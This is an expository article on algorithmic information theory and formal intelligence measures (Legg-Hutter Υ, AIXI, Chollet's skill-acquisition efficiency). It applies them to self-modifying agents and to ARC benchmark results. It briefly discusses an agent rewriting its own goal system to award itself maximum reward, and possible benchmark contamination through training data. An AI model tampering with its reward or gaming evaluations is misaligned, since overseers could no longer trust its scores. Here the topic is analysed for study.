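# Measures of intelligence from algorithmic information theory and their use for self-modifying agents

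## Complexity, prediction and agents: the concepts needed

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) recounts that Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness. Computer scientists later based definitions of machine intelligence on the same measure. Those definitions bear on what it means for a program to replace itself with a more intelligent one, and on how much more intelligent the replacement can be.

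An exact answer needs a unit for measuring programs and a score for behaviour. It is also limited by what any program can work out about other programs or itself.

### The length of the shortest program

A one-line program can produce the alternating million-bit string 010101… by printing "01" 500,000 times. If a million-bit string instead records tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can produce it. About the best a programmer can do is copy all million bits into the program and print them.

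Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, quantifies this difference. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. The program runs on a fixed *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of rules acting on an unlimited tape. A universal one can simulate any other from a description of its rules, so it acts as a general-purpose programming language. The program for the alternating string is nearly all fixed instructions. Only the count grows with the string, and 500,000 takes 19 bits to write in binary.

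Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) support the claim about coin tosses with a counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, and each prints at most one string. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so the fraction of these strings with complexity below $n-k$ is less than $2^{-k}$. For a million tosses and $k = 20$, the chance of compressing the sequence by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

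High complexity is therefore not a sign of sophistication, and the complexity of a program's text does not measure the program's intelligence. Sequences of coin tosses typically have close to the highest $K$ possible for their length, and a program padded with random data has a high $K$ even if it behaves unintelligently.

*Conditional complexity*, $K(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input. Let $y$ be the coin-toss string and $x$ the same string with every bit flipped. Then $K(x)$ is close to a million bits, while $K(x|y)$ is only the length of the instruction "flip every bit". Similarly, a new version of a program may be enormous even though a few dozen bits are enough to produce it from the old version. By the chain rule, the complexity of a pair of strings equals the complexity of the first plus the conditional complexity of the second given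 the first, up to an error that grows only logarithmically.

All of this depends on the reference machine, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Grünwald and Vitányi argue it with compilers. Suppose that the shortest Java program for $x$ has a certain length. Someone writes, once and for all, a Lisp program that translates Java into Lisp. The translator followed by the Java program is then a way of producing $x$ in Lisp, so the Lisp complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The argument runs equally well in the other direction. For any two universal languages, therefore,

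$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. Kolmogorov thought this good enough to speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* as something practically unique, a remark that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports.

The constant can be large. It hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any given string has minimal complexity on some machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make such a machine by altering an ordinary universal machine so that one very short input runs the long program for a chosen string. Such alterations can also reverse which of two strings counts as more complex. A statement like "this string has complexity 412" therefore means little on its own. The theory supports firm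 claims about how complexity grows, or about differences much larger than the constant.

### Short programs as likely explanations

Solomonoff wanted the measure for prediction. A predictor must say what comes next after the data seen so far, but infinitely many programs reproduce that data and then continue it differently. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, illustrates the problem with a question from IQ tests: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? The rule $2k$ gives 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same first four numbers but then gives 58. People answer 10, and the usual justification is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

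Solomonoff's *universal prior* makes the preference exact. Imagine feeding the reference machine $U$ a program whose bits come from coin tosses. A particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ turns up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so the probability that the machine outputs $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so the data would have to be about a thousand times more probable under it for the two to end up with equal weight.

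Short programs get more weight partly because no one can spread equal weight over infinitely many hypotheses, so the weights have to shrink somewhere. That alone does not force them to shrink with length from the start, and someone who doubts that the world is simple can doubt the prior too. Solomonoff proved that if some computable process generates the data, the expected sum of the squared prediction errors over an endless sequence is finite, with a bound that grows with the complexity of the process. The predictor therefore makes few mistakes when the process is simple.

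Solomonoff's original sum was infinite because, as Bédard explains, some programs print $x$ whatever bits follow them. There are $2^n$ ways to add $n$ bits to such a program, so the extended programs of each length add the same amount to the total. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin and Chaitin fixed this by allowing only *self-delimiting* programs, whose own bits determine where they end. No valid program is then the beginning of another, and the weights of all programs together cannot exceed 1. $K$ is defined using only programs of this kind.

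### Agents, policies and value

Unlike a predictor, an agent takes actions that change what it sees next. Legg and Hutter use the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The record of these exchanges, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$, is the *history*.

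An agent's *policy*, $\pi$, gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An *environment*, $\mu$, likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The framework does not describe the internal workings of either.

In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed (0, 1 or 2) and gets a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "two heads" is right in 81% of rounds and "one head" in 18%. When the player does not know the coins' probabilities, a good policy is to keep count of the results and adjust the guesses to match.

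The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. When the future is endless, which policy is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles on a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle forever. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, but the second overtakes the first after cycle 640.

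The usual remedy is to discount, that is, to multiply a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the agent in effect looks about 20 cycles ahead. But any such choice builds in a horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore put the condition on the environments: no environment may ever pay out more than 1 in total. Value is then simply

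$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

The coin game could satisfy the condition by paying $2^{-k}$ for a correct guess in round $k$. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head then has value ½, and always guessing no heads has value ¼.

A program can describe any computable environment $\mu$, so each one has a complexity $K(\mu)$ and a weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ under the universal prior. Legg and Hutter define a policy's *universal intelligence*, Υ, as the sum of its values in all computable environments, using these weights. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, attains the maximum Υ.

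### What a program can find out about programs

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this in every case.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a program $H$ can always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. We can then build a second program, $D$, which takes the text of a program and uses $H$ to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, $D$ loops forever; if not, $D$ stops. When $D$ is run on its own text, it must therefore halt if and only if it does not halt, so $H$ cannot exist. One can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting confirms that it never will. The same obstacle prevents us from computing $K$, because a search for the shortest program cannot always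 rule out shorter candidates that are still running.

Bédard then presents Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial property of the function that a program computes. For example, no general procedure can decide whether a program ever outputs a 1, or whether two programs always give the same answers. A proof about one particular program may still be easy, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs.

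Despite these limits, a program can be written that uses its own source code. Stephen Kleene showed this in 1938 with his *recursion theorem*. The program does not need to contain an infinite series of descriptions within descriptions. Let $f(e, y)$ be a procedure that takes the text of a program, $e$, and ordinary input, $y$. Then there is a program that, on input $y$, does what $f$ does when $e$ is that program's own text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives two small examples: a program that prints its own text, and a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

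A program can use a template to print its own source code without opening its own file. In the Python example in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), the program stores its code as a string with a gap, fills the gap with a quoted copy of that string, and prints the result, which is its complete source text. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) compares the construction to a translator that mechanically turns any program expecting its own code as an extra input into one that doesn't need that input. The construction also extends to a family of programs, each with access to the code of all the others.

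A second version of the theorem, due to Hartley Rogers, applies to procedures that rewrite programs. Let $f$ be any computable procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. Then some program $e$ has the same input–output behaviour as its rewritten version $f(e)$, though their texts may differ. So no computable rewriting procedure can improve the input–output behaviour of every program. The rewritten program may still run faster, because the theorem covers only outputs.

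An agent can therefore have complete access to its own code. But Rice's theorem still applies, so the agent cannot in general determine what the code will do.

### Three meanings of "modifying itself"

People use the phrase "a program modifies itself" for quite different events. One of Legg and Hutter's simplest agents keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. In the coin game with biased coins, this agent's guesses will drift towards two heads.

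By then the agent has updated its stored data and behaves differently, but its code is the same as on the first round. Its policy is also the same, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history, including histories full of heads. In this vocabulary, an agent learns while following a fixed policy.

Rewriting code is a separate matter and need not alter behaviour. The agent might replace its table look-up with a faster routine and go on making the same choices. If it instead rewrote the line that makes it act at random, changing the rate from one time in ten to one in a hundred, its later choices would differ. *Self-modification* in the strict sense is a change that an agent makes to the program that will determine its later behaviour. The program that runs after the change is the *successor*.

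Whether a change counts as a change to code or to data depends on which layer is treated as the fixed machine. A universal machine stores the rules of the machine it simulates as data on its own tape. Editing those rules changes the simulated program, but it changes only the memory of the simulator.

Seen from outside, an agent that repeatedly rewrites its code still follows a single policy, provided that nothing else changes the code. The history so far, together with any random choices, determines which version is running, so the history determines the probability of each possible next action. The value of the first program therefore already includes all the reward that its successors will receive. To test whether a successor is more intelligent than its predecessor, one has to score the two programs separately. One way is to start both with an empty history in every environment. Another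 is to compare the reward each would collect from the moment of replacement onwards, in the situation the agent has reached. A successor specialized for that situation may score higher than its predecessor by the second method but lower by the first.

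## How the main definitions score an agent

Judging whether a successor is more intelligent than the program it replaces requires a rule that scores each program's behaviour. Legg and Hutter's rule adds up the rewards an agent can earn. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rule that instead measures how efficiently a system learns. The two rules can rank a program and its successor differently.

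### From a verbal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet's definition centres on judgement and adapting to circumstances, W. F. Dearborn's on learning from experience, and Robert Sternberg's on achieving whatever one wants in life. Most of the definitions they collected describe someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the working definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

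An agent needs some way to find out what its goal is. Legg and Hutter used the same method as animal trainers, in which the environment sends a reward that indicates how well the agent is doing. They chose it because they did not want to build one fixed goal into every agent and could not assume that an agent understands language. The agent always tries to collect reward, but different environments reward different things, so the same agent can face a game of chess in one and a maze in another.

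For the "wide range" they took every environment that a program can describe. Randomness is no obstacle, because the program only has to compute the probabilities. Without this restriction, some environments would be impossible to simulate in a test, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The score of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu,$$

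where $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the cap of 1 on total reward. Each term is the policy's value in one environment multiplied by that environment's weight. Since the weights add up to at most 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1.

The cap on total reward keeps the score finite and prevents any environment from adding more to it than that environment's weight. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) describe an environment with no cap that pays the agent whichever number it picks, 0 or 1. One agent always picks at random. Another picks 0 for the first 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and picks at random after that. The random agent leads by about 50 to 0 after 100 rounds, but trails by about 2,500 to 4,900 after 5,000. If the game never ends, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the agents.

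### Why simple environments count for more

The universal prior gives simple environments the most weight. Legg and Hutter defend this choice from the agent's point of view. An agent in an unknown environment has the same problem as someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8, because many hypotheses fit the data. With these weights, agents that favor simple explanations do better on average.

A more intelligent agent can still do worse in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time. The player gets each note he says yes to, except in the thirteenth round, when saying yes gets him shot. A sensible player will have learned to say yes by then, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The sum includes such environments, but describing the exception takes extra bits, so they get less weight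 than the same game without it.

Legg and Hutter report that Edmonds used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. The theorem holds that no method outperforms any other when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply, because their average uses uneven weights.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments, whether or not they are difficult. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and they show that a very complex environment can be very easy. For example, an environment could have an intricate web of relationships between actions and observations but pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing succeeds. If the score is to reward the use of Occam's razor, the weights have to depend on the complexity of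 the environment rather than that of a good solution, because a hypothesis describes how the environment works, including the parts that have no effect on reward. An environment where every policy succeeds doesn't affect comparisons between agents, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

### Scoring a program and its successor

Suppose program A rewrites itself as program B, and we test both from an empty history. They earn different rewards in three environments and the same rewards in all others, so only those three affect the comparison.

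| Complexity | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | A's weighted value | B's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.12500 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11250 | 0.10000 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.00625 | 0.02813 |
| 8 bits | 0.00391 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00039 | 0.00352 |
| Total | | | | 0.119 | 0.132 |

By this measure the rewrite is an improvement, although B does worse than A in the simplest environment. B loses 0.0125 there and gains 0.025 in the other two combined, mostly in the 5-bit environment. In the 8-bit environment, the agent goes from near failure to near success, but this adds only about 0.003 to its score. A drop of 0.025 in its value in the simplest environment would cancel that out. If B had earned less than 0.7 in the simplest environment, the rewrite would have lowered the agent's score. The complexities in the table hold for one reference machine, and a different machine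 could reverse the ranking.

An owner who plans to use the program only in the 3-bit environment would rightly prefer A. Υ measures average performance over all computable environments, and a user may care about very few of them.

One can read Legg and Hutter's examples as a series of rewrites of an agent. Their table-keeping agent beats one that acts at random, because most environments have some regularity that a table of past results will pick up. But in an environment that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, the best strategy is to alternate actions. The agent cannot learn this, because its table does not record its previous action. A second version can learn it, because its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards.

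This second version still considers only the next reward, so it does poorly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next round and receives $2^{-k-1}$. Resting for both rounds gives less than a fifth of that. A third version, which adds up the next two expected rewards before it acts, will climb.

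Legg and Hutter argue informally that Υ rises with each version, but they don't account for the extra rounds the agent needs to fill a larger table. If an environment gives half its total reward in the first round, the agent can miss much of the reward while filling the table. The larger agent probably scores higher overall, but not necessarily in every environment.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a lower score than even the simplest of these learning agents. It plays chess very well but can do nothing else, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. If the chess environment had a complexity of 200 bits, perfect play would add at most $2^{-200}$ to the score. So an agent that adds a world-class chess engine to itself and changes nothing else barely raises its Υ.

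### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter's AIXI attains the highest possible Υ, provided that the agent and the score use the same reference machine. The reason is that a policy's value in an environment is an average over possible histories, and a weighted sum of averages is itself an average. One can therefore mix all the environments into a single one, $\xi$, and compute the value there:

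$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V^\pi_\xi, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu.$$

Υ is roughly how well an agent does on average in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely to be drawn. The agent is not told which environment it is in.

AIXI maximizes expected future reward by definition. Before each action, it multiplies each environment's initial weight by the probability that the environment would have produced the observations and rewards so far. It then considers all possible continuations and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

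In an example with only two environments, one is 3 bits long and the other 5 bits. In the 3-bit environment, the left lever gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ and the right lever gives nothing. In the 5-bit environment, the levers are swapped. The 3-bit environment has four times the weight of the other, so AIXI pulls left first. It keeps pulling left if it gets a reward, and otherwise rules out the 3-bit environment and switches to the right lever for good, having missed only the first reward of ½. Its score is $\frac18 \times 1 + \frac1{32} \times \frac12$, or about 0.141. An agent that tried the right lever first would score about 0.094. Getting the maximum reward in both environments would give a score of about 0.156, but no policy can achieve this, because an agent has to choose its first lever before it has any evidence.

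Υ therefore has a maximum below the score for perfect knowledge, and no series of rewrites can raise an agent's score above it. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI is not computable, because it needs the value of $K$ for every environment. Even with those values, searching through all possible futures would be infeasible.

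### Reward, computation and learning speed

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by the reward an agent collects. They grant that an agent could be intelligent, in an abstract sense, without pursuing any goal, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. They count consciousness, creativity and understanding only as far as these qualities affect performance.

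A more specific objection is that if the environment is the whole universe, it seems strange to cap its total reward at 1. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe itself gives no rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot. If this interpretation happened inside the agent and the agent fully controlled it, the agent could give itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for convenience they treat this system as part of the environment. This simplification is riskier for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the score is meaningful only if the agent cannot also rewrite the goal system.

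Υ also does not penalize an agent for using more computation. Some other definitions do take resources into account. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter regard such a condition as either superfluous or wrong. They argue that it is superfluous if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, because every agent is then subject to them anyway. If the limits are avoidable and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would get the same score as a clever algorithm with the same behaviour. They consider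 efficiency an important goal for engineers but leave it out of the definition.

The rat example is persuasive, but the first half of the reply is weaker than it looks. In the formal model, the environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes. A short program that factors a thousand-digit number by trying every possible divisor would never finish in practice, but it succeeds in the model. Υ therefore doesn't reflect limits on computation, even if they are part of reality. A rewrite that makes an agent's program a thousand times faster without changing its choices has no effect on its score. Other researchers have defined versions of the measure that limit an agent's time and memory.

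Legg and Hutter have a better answer on slow learning. Υ has no explicit penalty for it, but does test how quickly an agent learns from data, because a slow learner misses rewards. How much it misses depends on the environment. If the reward halves each round, an agent that wastes the first three rounds loses seven-eighths of the total. If the reward is 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds, the same agent loses 0.3%.

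An agent that knows the right lever from the start does even better and gets full marks under Υ, although it has learned nothing. Legg and Hutter themselves, however, attribute the ability to deal with a difficult problem immediately to experience rather than intelligence.

### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition on this difference between having a skill and acquiring it. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks based on his work, developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of ranking all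 possible systems on one absolute scale. He thinks a test of general intelligence needs a human frame of reference, with tasks and starting knowledge that allow a fair comparison with people.

Chollet's model has two programs where Legg and Hutter have one policy. The *intelligent system* learns, and it produces a *skill program* that performs the task. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and revises the skill program. During evaluation, the last skill program runs without further help from the system, and its results determine the skill level.

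Chollet measures everything else in terms of program length. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level in the evaluation, and $S_{\text{train}}$ the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. Let $M_0$ be the intelligent system before training. The *generalisation difficulty* is

$$G = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, M_0)}{K(S)}.$$

$G$ is near 0 if the simplest behaviour that works in training also works in the evaluation, and can approach 1 if the evaluation requires something quite different. Chollet describes the ratio as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which fits the name.

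The *priors* term is the share of the solution that the system contains from the start:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid M_0)}{K(S)}.$$

*Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives in training. If $M_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data that arrives then,

$$X = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \bigl[K(S \mid M_t) - K(S \mid M_t, d_t)\bigr].$$

Data that has no bearing on the task adds nothing to $X$, and neither does data that repeats what the system has retained. The contribution of a task is then, in outline, the level of skill times

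$$\frac{G}{P + X}.$$

Chollet averages this over the possible training sequences that bring the system up to the required skill, weighted by their probability, and then over the tasks, weighted by their importance to the tester.

Suppose that $S$ is 100 bits long and that three learners reach the same skill. The first starts with 20 of those bits and gets the other 80 from training, so $P = 0.2$ and $X = 0.8$. If the generalisation difficulty $G$ is 0.4, the ratio is also 0.4. The second starts from the same point but keeps forgetting, and has to receive the same useful information three times. Its $X$ is therefore 2.4, and its ratio falls to 0.15. The third starts with 80 of the bits and needs only 20 more. Its priors and experience still add up to 1, but its $G$ cannot be higher than 0.2, because only 20 bits were missing when it started. If its $G$ is 0.1, its ratio is also 0.1.

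Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a learner uses information. It leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which he mentions as other things one could measure. A learner that needs a data centre can therefore get the same score as one that runs on a phone. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, though he finds it hard to deny that this is a manifestation of intelligence.

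### Adding a skill or improving the learner

Program A in the table above earned 0.2 in the 5-bit environment. Suppose it has two possible successors. One contains a ready-made solution for that environment, and the other has a better learning routine and works out the solution within the first few rounds. If both earn 0.9 there and match A elsewhere, Υ rises by about 0.022 in either case.

Chollet's formula distinguishes between the two successors. The first contains the solution from the start, so $P$ is close to 1 and $G$ is close to 0, and the task adds almost nothing to its score. The second starts with no more of the solution than A did. If its new routine needs less experience than A would to reach the same skill, it scores higher than A on this task.

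In practice, a better learning routine would probably help in many environments and so raise Υ further. But Υ is a single total and does not show where a rise comes from. Many ready-made solutions to simple problems could raise it just as much. The source matters because a better learner may go on to improve itself in ways that a collection of solutions will not.

Chollet's formula can score a self-modifying agent differently depending on when measurement starts. Suppose an agent spends a month learning a task and then writes what it has learned into its code. That information counts as experience if measurement starts at the beginning of the month, but as a prior if it starts at the rewrite. In the second case, the rewritten agent gets almost no credit for the task even though it performs as well as before. A tester who wants to know whether the rewrite improved the learner therefore has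 to use tasks that neither version has prepared for.

### The ARC benchmarks

Both definitions contain $K$, so no one can compute either score exactly. Chollet's paper also introduced a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet's definition motivates the test, but the score is the fraction of tasks solved and isn't calculated with his formula. Chollet tried to control priors and experience through the test's design instead of measuring them. The tasks rely on priors as close as possible to those humans are born with, and each comes with only a few examples.

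Recent models score close to the maximum on the first two versions of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. A right answer does not show how the solver found it, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 have learned a task's rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related applications.

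Accuracy also does not show how much an answer cost to produce. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and cites this as support for Chollet's approach. However, the survey compares the cost of running the systems, and Chollet's formula measures a different kind of efficiency.

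ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes closer to the definition. The solver plays a simple game without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim. The score for each level compares the AI's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize divides the human's number by the AI's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The number of actions is a rough measure of experience, because the solver learns about the game by acting in it. The score doesn't count internal reasoning, and neither does Chollet's formula. But the score has no term for priors.

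On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games, at a cost of $26,000. When the benchmark launched in March, every frontier model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. The September score was achieved with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

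Results depend heavily on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning and enabled compaction, which summarises old context when it grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with this harness, against 7.8% with the official harness of the time. That is nearly a fivefold increase, while OpenAI's title gives a threefold one, so the two comparisons may not cover the same games. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if they are available to all users and the developer reports them and their cost. He ruled out any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

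Under his definition, such a harness adds priors that the model did not have. These priors can greatly affect the score. In an experiment that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Training can also supply priors, and these are harder to detect. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and in July the model scored 30.2% on the benchmark, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributes the lead to stronger reasoning. The Decoder reports that the gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern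 fits training on data from the same genre of puzzle, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

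## How the score depends on the chosen programming language

In the earlier example, rewriting program A as program B raises the score from 0.119 to 0.132. On a second reference machine, the three environments that separate the programs might have complexities of 2, 8 and 10 bits instead of 3, 5 and 8:

| Complexity on first machine | Complexity on second machine | Weight on second machine | A's weighted value | B's weighted value |
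|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.25000 | 0.22500 | 0.20000 |
| 5 bits | 8 bits | 0.00391 | 0.00078 | 0.00352 |
| 8 bits | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.00010 | 0.00088 |
| Total | | | 0.226 | 0.204 |

Both programs behave exactly as they did before, but the rewrite now counts as a loss.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the complexity of any environment by at most a constant, $C$. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so the weight can grow or shrink by a factor of up to $2^C$. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 3 bits, yet the first environment's weight doubles and the second's falls to an eighth.

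Υ also gets most of its value from short programs, where the constant matters most. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any choice of machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

A rewrite that ranks above the original is certain to stay ahead on a new machine if its total weighted gains are more than $4^C$ times its total weighted losses. This is because the change of machine can at worst divide the gains by $2^C$ and multiply the losses by $2^C$. B's gains over A are only twice its losses, and a shift of one bit per environment, to 2, 6 and 9 bits, is enough to reverse the ranking. If $C$ is 10 bits, the guarantee requires gains about a million times the losses.

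The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory treat this choice as largely insignificant because the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. A Solomonoff predictor with a poorly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra errors before the data outweigh its initial bias. An agent's data, however, depend on its actions. If its initial weights discourage it from trying something, it may never get the evidence that would correct them. Leike and Hutter conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

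### Hibbard's two results

Hibbard showed how to build a machine that gives one chosen environment a weight of 1/2. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Programs that begin with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1 never halt. If a program begins with $n+1$ zeros, the machine runs the rest of it on an ordinary universal machine, so the new machine is universal too. All other environments together have a weight of at most $2^{-n}$, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment.

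With $n = 10$, the other environments together add less than 0.001 to a score. If the chosen environment is the one where A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.8, A scores higher, about 0.45 to 0.40. If it is the one where A earns 0.1 and B earns 0.9, B scores higher, about 0.45 to 0.05. Hibbard concluded that an unbiased measure needs some constraint on the reference machine.

Equal weights do not solve the problem either. Hibbard also studied a finite version of the measure, in which each environment is a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. He gave all tables with the same number of states equal weight and required that an environment never return to an earlier state. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

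For any state and action, the proof pairs each table that gives a reward of 0 there with one that gives 1 and is otherwise identical. Because the agent visits the state at most once, it cannot tell from experience which of the two tables it is in. The same holds at every step, so no way of choosing actions is better than any other. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Legg and Hutter had set aside because their weights are uneven. A useful measure needs uneven weights, so that the past is evidence about the future, but Hibbard's first result shows that unevenness alone can favour almost anything.

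### Leike and Hutter's hostile prior

Leike and Hutter built a machine that makes AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. (They discount later rewards instead of capping the total, and they scale values to lie between 0 and 1.) The construction starts from an ordinary weighted mixture of all environments, $\xi$. It adds one environment, $\nu$, which responds exactly as $\xi$ would for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays nothing from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

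$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is as legitimate a universal mixture as $\xi$.

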